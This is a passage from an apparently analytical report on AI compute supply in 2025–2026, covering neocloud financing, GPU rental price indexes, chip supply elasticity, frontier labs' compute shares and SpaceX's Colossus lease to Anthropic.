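Nvidia's backing can add compute when money is the limit, because it can get a data centre built that otherwise would not exist. If chips are scarce instead, the backing mostly affects who owns them. Even when money is the limit, the provider isn't entirely responsible for the gain, since without CoreWeave Nvidia could have given its guarantee to another borrower.

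Other chip designers have copied the idea of backing cloud providers' leases. Google backs leases that Fluidstack signs, which lets the landlords borrow for the buildings, and Fluidstack then sells computing time to AI labs. TensorWave, which runs only AMD's chips, relies on AMD's credit for a $6.5 billion lease in Texas.

### When orders bring new factories

Over several years, a provider's orders can add chips as well as move them around. The two elasticities that Prest and colleagues used for oil work for chips too. The difference is that a provider buys chips, whereas an oil field supplies oil, so the additional part is the new production that the provider's order brings about:

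**additional share of chips = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + other buyers' demand elasticity)**

With chip output fixed, the supply elasticity is zero and so is the additional share. (Chip supply doesn't work exactly like this, because makers ration by queue as well as by price, but with fixed output the result is the same. An extra order at the front of the queue pushes somebody else back.)

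TSMC is responding to demand. It has nearly 25 building projects under way, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), and over the next few years it will build 13 advanced chip and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six more abroad. It has brought its second Arizona factory forward to the third quarter of 2027 and added another factory in Tainan for 3-nanometre chips, one of its most advanced types, which should start mass production in the first half of 2028. Its total capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, though most of the new capacity will now go to advanced chips.

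Chip supply is responding to demand slowly and rather cautiously. In October TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44 per cent but left its capital budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). The budget of $60 billion to $64 billion was still a record, and Goldman Sachs expected it to reach $85 billion in 2027. Even so, a new factory prompted by chip orders in late 2026 would be unlikely to produce chips until 2028 or later.

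It's also unclear how much a specialised provider's order influences TSMC's decisions about capacity. The order reaches TSMC through Nvidia, combined with other buyers' orders, and TSMC considers cloud companies' finances when it decides how much to build. A five-year contract with a rich customer should influence TSMC more than the plans of a heavily indebted provider. If TSMC discounts those plans, the long-run additional share will be lower than the elasticities for chip buyers in general imply.

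### Borrowed money

Finance tightened in the autumn of 2026. Global issuance of AI-related debt fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). In October the shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN dropped by 15 to 20 per cent in a single week, and the yield on CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15 per cent. At that rate, a company would pay more than $150 million a year in interest on each new $1 billion it borrowed.

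CoreWeave's existing debt is expensive. In the third quarter the company paid $846 million in net interest, about 23 per cent of its $3.66 billion revenue, and lost $709 million. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that it then ruled out new unsecured debt, meaning loans not backed by specific assets, for the time being. One analyst called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business" even as its revenue grew by 168 per cent.

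Loans against hardware were still available, but on tighter terms. Nebius took a $3.5 billion, 364-day loan from Citi that becomes more expensive every 90 days, and Crusoe borrowed against gas generators. Lambda's lenders release money only as each data hall switches on. A short-term loan like Nebius's only works if longer-term lenders refinance it within the year.

Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, argues that many providers will not manage that, because their chips lose value faster than the providers pay down their loans. He says lenders now want a source of repayment that doesn't depend on the price of compute. This seems too pessimistic about the best deals. If a creditworthy customer has promised five years of rent and the loan ends before the contract does, the resale value of the chips hardly matters. The argument is much stronger where the debt outlasts the contract, or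 where the customer might not pay.

Reliance on a few customers makes that second risk serious. Nscale had signed contracts worth $103.4 billion by October 2026, but most of that depended on data halls that had not yet opened. *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Microsoft then cancelled a data-centre project with Nscale in Britain, which put the company's planned share sale at risk. Microsoft also passed up an option to more than double a separate deal with Nscale in Texas (ServerNews, *Microsoft не воспользовалась опционом на расширение многомиллиардного договора аренды ИИ ЦОД Nscale*, 2026). By November it was reviewing projects with Nebius and IREN as well. Nscale and its lenders can't absorb the loss of a large customer the way a provider with fifty customers of similar size could.

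How much this borrowing added to the industry's total capacity before it dried up depends on what the lenders would otherwise have done with their money. Until 2026 the largest hyperscalers paid for most of their building out of operating cash and needed little from lenders, so loans to CoreWeave probably brought in money that would not have gone into AI at all. But as long as chips or buildings were the limit, extra money could add capacity only if it brought extra buildings into use. By late 2026 the hyperscalers' spending was consuming most of their operating profits, which made outside money more valuable, but it had also become much harder to find.

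CoreWeave increasingly relies on advances from customers and expects about $9 billion of them. These advances probably add less to total funding for compute than a loan from a pension fund with no other interest in AI would, because the customers want compute and could have paid another builder for it.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CNBC on 22 October that demand for specialised providers' compute was extremely strong and that only a shortage of working capital, which he expected to be temporary, was holding them back. Three days later Elon Musk predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 of them. Nvidia sells chips to these companies, and Musk's SpaceX, which had just raised $40 billion of debt for GPUs, competes with them. The two claims are compatible, because demand for compute can be strong even while many of the companies renting it out fail. クラウド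 Watch's *需要は強いのに売られるネオクラウド 80％超が独立維持は困難との予測も* (2026) includes a forecast almost as pessimistic as Musk's, that more than 80 per cent of specialised providers will struggle to stay independent.

### When a provider fails

A bankrupt provider's chips will mostly keep running. Whoever ends up owning them has a reason to leave them on as long as customers pay more than the cost of electricity, staff, repairs and the building. The purchase price doesn't affect that choice because it has already been spent. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H100 and its share of the server costs about 12 cents an hour.

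Feeley expects creditors to recover most of their money from sites with working power and from rights to connect to the grid, and to value the GPUs like old stock. Companies with strong credit would then buy all of these assets at a discount. A transfer could still delay labs. Lenders, landlords and the customer may dispute who controls the machines, and a training run that needs thousands of chips at once cannot easily continue on half of them. But these interruptions should last weeks or months, while the chips have a working life of several years.

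Unfinished projects are more vulnerable, and there are many of them. CoreWeave's contracted power in mid-2026 was more than twice its active power. AMD's credit backed TensorWave's Texas lease, but the hall had no construction funding. Firmus, which rents out chips in Melbourne and Singapore, withdrew its share sale in October and owed up to $550 million by December in advance payments for chips in Batam, Indonesia. If a company in that position cannot pay, the chips go to the next buyer and the hall stays empty. The world loses almost no compute if chips are the limit, but if buildings are the limit, it loses the compute the hall would have held until another developer takes over the site.

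Feeley thinks buyers will most want land with a grid connection, so the better sites would probably be sold and finished late. The weaker sites, which only an optimistic borrower would have developed, may never open. They also have the highest share of additional capacity, because no hyperscaler was waiting to take them.

### Putting numbers on the additional share

A rough estimate depends on how likely each input is to be the limit and on b, the share of the provider's powered and financed capacity that nobody else would have opened by the same date. When buildings or money are the limit, the additional share, a, equals b. When chips are the limit, a is about 0.1, mostly from faster installation. Weighting the two cases by their probability gives the figures below. The probabilities are judgements informed by the evidence from Microsoft and TSMC, and b is close to a guess.

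| Case | Chance that chips are the limit | b | Additional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large provider, late 2025 | 25% | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| All specialised providers, late 2025 | 25% | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| One large provider, late 2026 | 60% | 0.5 | 0.26 |
| All specialised providers, late 2026 | 60% | 0.7 | 0.34 |

b is higher for the whole sector than for a single provider because fewer rivals remain to take over the sites. For a single provider, raising b from 0.3 to 0.8 raises the estimate for late 2025 from 0.25 to about 0.6, and the estimate for late 2026 from 0.2 to about 0.4. For a reader who believes Global Data Center Hub over TSMC, and so puts the chance that chips were the limit in late 2026 at only 25 per cent, the 2025 figures apply to both years.

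The range is even wider for capacity that opens in 2029 or later, because chip factories and rival builders will have had time to respond. With a supply elasticity between 0.5 and 2 and a demand elasticity of 1, between a third and two-thirds of the extra chips would be additional if TSMC gives the provider's orders as much weight as anyone else's. If TSMC largely ignores them, the share could be close to zero.

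## What GPU rental prices say about scarcity

Additional capacity should make GPUs cheaper to rent than they would otherwise have been, so rental prices are a useful check on claims that new data centres have ended the shortage. They suggest that the shortage persisted at the end of 2026. A B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, rented for $2.31 an hour in early March, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. By early December the price was $8.92, according to Сизов (2026) in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, which retells a TechCrunch report. Both prices come from Ornn, a company that tracks what renters actually pay.

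These numbers are easy to misread, though. Different indexes measure different things, and few of them cover the contracts that frontier labs sign.

### Rents since 2023

The longest price series here is for the H100 and comes from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that also helps labs find chips to rent. It publishes a composite index, which averages prices from many cloud companies and marketplaces, and a price range for one-year contracts.

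| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

From late 2023 to October 2025, the composite fell by 57 per cent, but the middle of the contract range fell by only about 43 per cent. The composite gives extra weight to hyperscalers, which charged far more than specialised providers in the early years. Patel and Nishball attribute this to the high margins hyperscalers were used to earning on ordinary cloud services. Much of the well-known fall in H100 prices therefore came from cuts in hyperscalers' list prices, which large customers may never have paid.

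The price of one-year H100 contracts rose by almost 40 per cent, from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Most observers had expected H100 rents to keep falling in 2026 as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. Half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left. The composite hardly moved over the same months, so it gave no sign that a shortage had begun. Providers tend to leave their on-demand prices unchanged for long periods, so in a shortage data centres fill up before those prices rise.

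The B200's rental price rose much further. Tunguz reported that Ornn's price more than doubled, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in mid-April. By early December it had nearly quadrupled.

On 28 November the H100 rented for $2.95 and the H200 for $6.88, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The two chips do the same arithmetic, so each counts as one H100e, but the H200 differs mainly in having more and faster memory. Renters were apparently paying more than twice as much to get that memory, which matters most for serving large models to customers. SemiAnalysis noted in the spring that H100s could still be the best value for training. So the worst of the shortage may have been in inference, and a researcher who could make do with H100s could rent them for far less than the headlines suggested.

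In November, Nvidia described a market still short of chips. Colette Kress, its finance chief and interim chief executive, told investors on the 17th that customers were renewing long leases on Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) at up to twice the original price, as 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) reported. She added that rents for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, had risen by more than 60 per cent since its launch. "Up to twice" is a maximum, and it can't be typical of H100s first rented in 2023. Those rented for around $3 an hour, so doubling the price would bring it to $6, about twice the going rate. The doubled contracts were more likely for H200s, or for H100s first rented when prices were near their 2025 low.

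### Why the indexes disagree

In mid-October 2026, one index put the rental price of an H100 at $2.74 an hour and another put it at $3.53. The lower figure covered completed rentals at specialised providers, with bigger deals weighted more heavily. The higher figure was the median of 36 advertised on-demand rates from 34 providers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). It isn't surprising that the advertised figure was higher, since big customers negotiate and nobody may be paying some of the advertised rates.

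For the B200, by contrast, Ornn reported the higher price. Its figure rose about 40 per cent in three months, from $6.38 to $8.92 in early December, while SemiAnalysis's rose about 20 per cent, from $5.52 to $6.62. Ornn uses actual transactions. SemiAnalysis has no contract survey for the B200 and relies on prices that its software collects from providers and marketplaces. Posted prices often lag behind the market, which would explain why the SemiAnalysis figure was lower after a steep rise.

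The spread can be much wider than this. In April 2026 SemiAnalysis' B200 index stood at $3.68 and Ornn's reached $4.95, while some customers were competing to pay $14 on Amazon's spot market, where Amazon sells spare capacity that it can take back. Prices can be safely compared over time only within one index, for one chip and one length of contract. SemiAnalysis' H100 composite for 2023 is almost the same as Ornn's H200 price for November 2026, but the similarity is meaningless because the two figures come from different indexes and cover different chips.

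### Spot prices and the contracts labs sign

SemiAnalysis divides the rental market into three parts. Short-term rentals, including spot and on-demand, last less than three months and often use leftover capacity. Contracts from three months to about three years serve start-ups and smaller AI developers. Frontier labs dominate the market for contracts of four or five years. These contracts are typically for 50 or 100 megawatts, enough to power about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and together they make up a very large part of what specialised providers rent out.

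A lab with a five-year contract pays the agreed rate whatever happens to the spot price. The two prices can differ widely even when neither is wrong. Suppose everyone expects a chip to rent for $3.00 an hour this year and for $2.40, $1.90, $1.50 and $1.20 in the following four years, as better chips come out. The average is $2.00, so (ignoring interest) a five-year contract at $2.00 is consistent with a spot price of $3.00, because the contract includes the years when the chip is older and rents for less. Customers often pay about a quarter of the contract in advance, which lowers the quoted rate further.

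A long contract isn't always cheaper, however. Some companies are so worried about getting chips later that they pay more than the current on-demand price to secure them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The report used price data from Silicon Data, another firm that tracks GPU rental prices.

Spot prices still partly reflect labs' demand, because labs rent on shorter terms when their large clusters aren't enough. In early 2026 they were adding capacity on terms of under four years. They were also renewing leases on old H100 and H200 clusters, which kept those chips from other customers. One-year rents are therefore a decent signal of whether labs' demand has spilled over into the rest of the market, but a poor estimate of what labs pay.

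### When supply and rents rise together

NVIDIA sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the three months to 25 October 2026, 110 per cent more than a year earlier. Revenue is an imperfect measure of supply because prices change, but newer chips also do more work per dollar. The world was therefore very likely adding compute much faster than the year before, yet GPU rental prices rose.

It would be wrong to conclude that the new supply had no effect. If demand had stayed the same, providers could have rented out the extra chips only by charging less. Since they charged more, the number of chips that customers wanted at any given price must have grown faster than the number available. In the short run, with a fixed number of chips to rent, a simple model gives

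**change in price = (growth in demand ÷ growth in supply)^(1/ε)**

where all three quantities are multiples (2 means a doubling) and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which customers rent more when the price falls by 1 per cent.

In a hypothetical year, supply doubles and rents rise by 35 per cent. If ε is 1, demand must have grown to 2.7 times its old level. Without the new chips, rents would also have reached 2.7 times their old level, twice what they actually reached. If ε is 0.5, they would have reached 5.4 times their old level, and if it is 2, 1.9 times. In all three cases the new supply kept rents much lower than they would otherwise have been, although a price chart would show only an increase.

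Some of the rise in rental prices in early 2026 did come from the supply side. Memory chip prices rose sharply, server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some providers delayed or abandoned projects that no longer looked profitable. Supply was still growing, but by less than providers had planned.

### How far extra supply lowers the price, and who gains

The same model works for a single provider. Suppose customers rent 1 million H100e at $3.00 an hour, and a provider adds 50,000 that would not otherwise have run anywhere. (If the provider's additional share were 0.4, it would need to install 125,000 to have this effect.)

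| Elasticity of demand | New price | Fall | Existing customers save, per hour | Total rent, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.72 | 9.3% | $279,000 | $2.86 million |
| 1 | $2.86 | 4.8% | $143,000 | $3.00 million |
| 2 | $2.93 | 2.4% | $72,000 | $3.07 million |

Finding users for 5 per cent more compute takes a big price cut if customers badly need a fixed amount (a low ε), but only a small one if many potential users are waiting for a slightly lower price.

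Most of the savings in this example go to existing customers at the expense of existing providers, who then find it harder to borrow for their next data centre. The table applies the new price to every rental at once, but a lab two years into a five-year contract saves nothing for another three years, while a start-up renting by the month gains immediately.

The extra chips need not go to labs either, even if a lab signs the contract for them. Suppose labs rent half of the million chips with a demand elasticity of 0.5, and everyone else rents the other half with an elasticity of 1.5. The price falls by about 4.7 per cent, so labs rent about 12,000 more chips and everyone else rents about 38,000 more. If the new provider rents all 50,000 to one lab, that lab rents about 38,000 fewer from other companies. This assumes that chips are interchangeable and that anyone can rent at the going price,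 which is less true of huge connected clusters than of small ones. Still, a provider's customer list could overstate how much compute labs gain from it.

The elasticity of demand is uncertain. SemiAnalysis called demand "relatively inelastic (for now)" in the spring, reasoning that companies that get five or ten times their money back from AI tools won't stop using them because rents rise. That seems right for the heaviest users over a few months. It's less convincing for a start-up with a fixed budget, or over several years, when customers can switch to smaller models.

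The price of using AI models fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose. Developers charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and Kress said token prices had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May. She argued that lower prices had increased usage and therefore demand for chips. She also pointed out that OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, was handling 3.5 times as many tokens as three months before.

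Whether this argument works depends on why tokens got cheaper. If better software halves both the chip time per token and the price, usage has to more than double before anyone needs more chips. But if developers cut prices by accepting thinner margins, any increase in usage requires more chips. Both were probably happening. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. It also reports that growth in companies' spending on AI had slowed sharply even as usage surged. If usage keeps outgrowing spending, developers will eventually struggle to pay these rents.

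### Signs of easing in November

In late November SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, a reduction of 20 to 35 per cent. *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) notes that small customers were now paying about the same as large ones such as Anthropic and Google. The premium small customers had paid to get any chips at all had nearly disappeared. *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (自由時報, 2026) reports from the same client note that Anthropic was also giving up about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, some 23 per cent below the market price.

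By 23 November Ornn's indexes had also fallen from their recent peaks, by 9 per cent for the B200, 16 per cent for the H200 and 24 per cent for the B300. Brokers told The Information, in *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, that some AI start-ups had rented too many servers and were quietly looking for customers to take the excess.

Elon Musk replied that SpaceX's average rent was still rising. He said groups of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper, while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). Musk's company rents out these GPUs, so he has every reason to talk the price up. But his claim fits the other evidence reasonably well, and the big clusters matter more for frontier development because a large training run can't use small groups of GPUs scattered across sites.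 SpaceX also had its own reasons to cut prices early, since most of its leases are short and it expects a large delivery of new chips next year.

Falling rents could mean that supply was catching up or that demand was weakening. The amount of compute in use distinguishes the two. If customers rent more chips as rents fall, supply has grown faster than demand, but if chips sit idle, demand has probably dropped. SpaceX's cuts look more like the first case and the start-ups' unwanted servers like the second, although one developer's mistake about its own needs isn't evidence that total demand fell.

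In November, American rules changed to restrict Chinese customers' remote use of advanced chips. This freed capacity for everyone else without any new construction, so it provides a rough test of scarcity. Finn Puklowski, who runs the provider General Compute, guessed that about one gigawatt might return to the market, but did not expect a glut. Ornn saw a small, one-off drop in on-demand prices, and Silicon Data saw no effect on demand. The B300's price had started falling in mid-October, before the rules, and the B200's price rose again by 4.7 per cent in the week to 28 November. The market therefore seems to have absorbed the capacity fairly easily. However, SpaceX was cutting its rents at the same time, so those few weeks can't provide a reliable estimate of elasticity.

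Even after these falls, B200 rental prices were far higher than in the spring. The shortage had eased somewhat for small customers but perhaps not at all for the largest.

### Did cheap compute speed up frontier research?

AI labs released better models both in 2024 and 2025, when GPU rents were low, and in 2026, when they rose sharply. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, while H100 rents were falling. The continued progress in 2026 is evidence against a simple link between low rents and fast progress.

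AI progress may well push up GPU rental prices. Tunguz found that every major model release since September 2025 preceded or coincided with a jump in the B200's rental price. He had less than a year of data, and releases were frequent enough that some would have coincided with price rises by chance. The link is still plausible, because a better model attracts more customers and its developer then needs more chips to serve them. SemiAnalysis attributed the early 2026 shortage partly to the popularity of Anthropic's coding tool. If better models raise rental prices, high prices will accompany fast progress even if expensive compute slows research.

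Rental prices at the time of a model's release may also differ from what its developer paid, because labs sign contracts and run experiments long before then. A model released in the cheap months of 2025 may have depended on chips rented at 2023 prices. On a multi-year contract, the developer's costs would barely have changed in between.

Prices also fell partly because the supply of chips grew, and that growth directly gave labs more machines. If progress did speed up in those years, the additional chips could explain it even if low rents had no effect of their own. To separate the two effects, we would need to know how many chips each lab had and how many its researchers could use, and rental prices don't measure either.

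## Who uses the capacity

At the end of 2025 the five frontier labs together used about 6.1 million H100e, out of roughly 16 million running worldwide. Others used most of the AI compute, so we can't assume that a specialised provider's chips go to a frontier lab.

To estimate the frontier share, f, we have to combine evidence published for other reasons. Providers' filings give the share of revenue from their largest customers, usually without naming them. Labs' filings and announcements name suppliers, but mostly give totals over many years. Outside estimates of each lab's compute let us check whether the contracts add up to a plausible total.

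### How much compute each lab has

The medians and ranges for 2025 come from Epoch AI's explorer, and the 2024 figures are its rougher estimates for a year earlier.

| Lab | December 2024 (H100e) | December 2025 (H100e) | 90 per cent range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
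| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |
| Sum of medians | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 | |

OpenAI disclosed its power capacity, so the estimate for OpenAI needs the fewest assumptions. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI added Nvidia chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, then converts the power for each chip type into H100 equivalents. As a check, it divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending ($16.3 billion in 2025) by typical chip rental prices, which gives 1.64 million H100 equivalents. The two methods agree less well for 2024, when the spending method gives about 506,000.

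Epoch AI starts its estimate for Anthropic from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of power. Because OpenAI had an obvious reason to make a competitor look small, Epoch AI widens the range. It also assumes that about half of the power fed Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are less efficient. Anthropic's spending is hard to reconcile with the memo, since Anthropic spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI but had about three-quarters as much power. Cheaper chips and a late surge in capacity could explain much of the gap. Amazon's Indiana campus also provides some physical evidence for a large total, because it alone held about 470,000 H100e, presumably nearly all for Anthropic.

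Google's and Meta's total capacity is known, but the share used by their AI labs is harder to estimate. Google owned about 5 million H100e. Epoch AI thinks 69 per cent of this was running, and that 46 per cent of the running capacity was used for DeepMind's work. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, but that business also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for companies, so this figure doesn't establish DeepMind's share. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's lab used roughly half of what was running, plus about 90,000 rented from others, but calls this split "pretty rough". Meta's systems for recommending posts and advertisements use most of the rest.

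SpaceXAI is simpler, with about 554,000 H100e in the two Colossus data centres and some 60,000 elsewhere. (The documentation's own model puts the total at 635,000, because it allows for a further group of chips having partly opened by December.)

The median estimates for the five labs add up to 38 per cent of the 16 million H100e in operation. They would be 51 per cent of the 12 million that a two-quarter installation delay implies. But a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, which are based on chips purchased, so Epoch AI's conclusion that the five labs probably used under half still seems right. Including the machines Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers would raise OpenAI's total by up to about a quarter, and the five labs' share by less than three percentage points.

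These figures also help estimate f₀, the share of the same chips that the labs would have used if another company had owned them. The labs added about 4.7 million H100e during 2025. If the world's running stock tripled, as the number of chips sold did, it grew by about 10.7 million H100e, and the labs took about 44 per cent of the increase. That is a reasonable starting value for f₀, though a hyperscaler with a large lab contract to fill would have given the labs a larger share.

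### CoreWeave's customers

One customer, listed in CoreWeave's filings as Customer A, provided 72 per cent of the company's revenue in 2025 and 45 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI is almost certain that this customer is Microsoft, long CoreWeave's biggest buyer, and that OpenAI was the second largest that quarter, at 20 per cent of revenue. No other customer provided more than 10 per cent.

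The frontier share therefore depends mostly on how Microsoft uses the chips, and neither company discloses this. The following cases use the first-quarter revenue shares.

| Assumption | OpenAI directly | Through Microsoft | Meta | Frontier share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft keeps everything | 20% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Half of Microsoft's capacity helps a lab | 20% | 22.5% | 5% | about 48% |
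| All of it does, and Meta is just under 10% | 20% | 45% | 10% | 75% |

The middle row is a guess, but both extremes are unlikely. Microsoft has been OpenAI's main supplier, and it could help OpenAI by passing on CoreWeave's machines or by freeing some of its own. It also sells cloud capacity to thousands of other companies and runs its own assistant. Some of that work uses OpenAI's models, but since a renegotiation in April 2026 OpenAI has earned no share of the revenue when Microsoft hosts them, so capacity used this way no longer brings OpenAI machines for research or money to rent them.

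Revenue shares also only approximate shares of compute. A customer on an old H100 contract may pay more per H100-equivalent than one with new Blackwell chips, so OpenAI, which accounts for 20 per cent of revenue, could have rather more or less than 20 per cent of the compute.

CoreWeave's customer mix has probably shifted towards labs since the first quarter. OpenAI signed contracts worth $22 billion in 2025, including a $6.5 billion expansion that autumn. Meta signed a six-year deal worth up to $14.2 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and another in April 2026, the same month Anthropic became a customer. Little of Meta's capacity was running at first. Meta accounted for less than 10 per cent of first-quarter revenue, from which Epoch AI infers that it was spending at most about $800 million a year, a third of the full rate under its first contract. CoreWeave's quarterly revenue then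 rose from about $2 billion to $3.66 billion by the third quarter, and deliveries on the labs' contracts likely explain a good part of the increase. A frontier share of around 0.5 seems fair for late 2026, and it could well be 0.6.

A large f doesn't mean that the labs depend heavily on CoreWeave. OpenAI's 20 per cent came to about $1.6 billion a year, while its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. That is about 3 per cent. Even if everything Microsoft rented from CoreWeave had gone to OpenAI, the total would have been about 10 per cent. (OpenAI's spending in the first quarter was probably below the year's average, so both percentages should be somewhat higher.)

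### Nebius, Crusoe and other providers

Microsoft is also a major customer of Nebius, IREN and Nscale, so the share of these providers' capacity used for frontier AI is uncertain for the same reason as CoreWeave's. Nebius also supplies Meta directly, and Meta agreed to pay it $3 billion over five years. Epoch AI attributes all of the capacity Meta rents to Meta's AI lab.

Crusoe developed the campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle supplies compute to OpenAI. Frontier developers use nearly all of Crusoe's capacity there, although its direct customer is a hyperscaler. They probably use a large share of Fluidstack's capacity too, because its customers are AI labs.

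Nscale and Lambda appear in Anthropic's plans on a much larger scale. Its draft prospectus listed commitments of up to $86 billion to the two companies, Parekh reported in October. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined total of at least $276.2 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic pays this money only as the three clouds deliver that capacity.

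The commitments to the smaller companies are much less certain. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to find financing, and $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment lapses if Lambda can't secure its facility lease, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Across all its suppliers, Anthropic reported about $895 billion in commitments of every kind. About $214 billion of that either depends on a condition, such as a supplier raising money, or can be terminated, and Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this portion by September 2027. These contracts are decent evidence of who would use the chips if the data centres open, but hardly any evidence of who uses the providers' chips now.

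Adding up named contracts probably overstates the share of capacity that frontier labs use. Providers announce deals with Meta or Anthropic because such deals impress lenders, while a hospital or small software company renting 64 chips does not make the news. According to Fortune (2025), CoreWeave credited three customers with most of its backlog growth in late 2025, and one of them, the start-up Poolside, was not a frontier lab.

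### SpaceX's lease to Anthropic

When Anthropic ran short of compute in 2026, the largest quick addition came from a competitor, SpaceX, which rented it the Colossus 1 data centre. SpaceX had built Colossus 1 to train its own Grok models, but struggled to connect it to its other data centres because of mismatched chips and delays in communication between the sites, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Renting it out let SpaceX earn money from machines it couldn't use well itself.

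Anthropic's deal with SpaceX began with Colossus 1 in May, and by June the agreements covered about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compared the terms in the two companies' filings. The September figure below comes from a document that Reuters saw, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026).

| Date of terms | Monthly payment | Total | When either side can give 90 days' notice |
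|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | $1.25 billion | about $45 billion | after the first three months |
| September 2026 | not stated | up to $84.5 billion | same notice period |
| October 2026 | about $3.1 billion, once SpaceX delivers everything in December | up to $120.5 billion | from January 2027 for one agreement, March for another |

Musk said the short notice was SpaceX's idea. SpaceX told the American securities regulator that if Anthropic left, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or go to SpaceX's own models. Under the October terms, Anthropic could lose the capacity, and SpaceX the income, by about April or May 2027.

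SpaceX received about $5.03 billion, 34.5 per cent of its revenue, from one unnamed customer in the third quarter, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. Anthropic's filing shows that it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the same quarter, about half of its $9.86 billion compute bill. Neither filing links the two sums, but they are very likely related. Anthropic said this compute cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, and blamed it for much of the quarter's operating loss.

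Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own leased data centres open, so it was likely to return some of SpaceX's chips eventually. On 12 November, 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) reported Musk's response to suggestions that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027. He said SpaceX would happily take the capacity back, but he expected the opposite.

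The roughly 50,000 H200s that Anthropic is reportedly giving up are a small part of the lease. At SpaceX's asking price of roughly $5 an hour, they would rent for about $180 million a month, or 6 per cent of the $3.1 billion that Anthropic is due to pay each month from December. SpaceX is offering them for early 2027, slightly sooner than the notice periods in the October filing seem to allow, so the cluster may have had its own end date. The return fits better with Anthropic swapping old, expensive chips for cheaper ones than with it needing less compute.

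Colossus 1 provides about 280,000 H100e, nearly a quarter of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. This was a big gain for Anthropic, but the site was already running and a frontier lab already had it. For the five labs together, a is zero and f and f₀ are both one, so the formula gives a gain of zero. In practice there was probably some gain, because SpaceX was making poor use of the site. The deal's additional capacity is whatever SpaceX has since built because it expected Anthropic's rent. SpaceX had deployed about 1.7 gigawatts by the end of September, and Musk expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year.

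If Anthropic leaves, most of this compute will stay with frontier developers. SpaceX could train Grok on it or rent it to Google, which was due to start renting 110,000 of SpaceX's GPUs in October 2026 for $920 million a month. A specialised provider that lost the same customer couldn't use the chips for its own research.

### Common errors in counting

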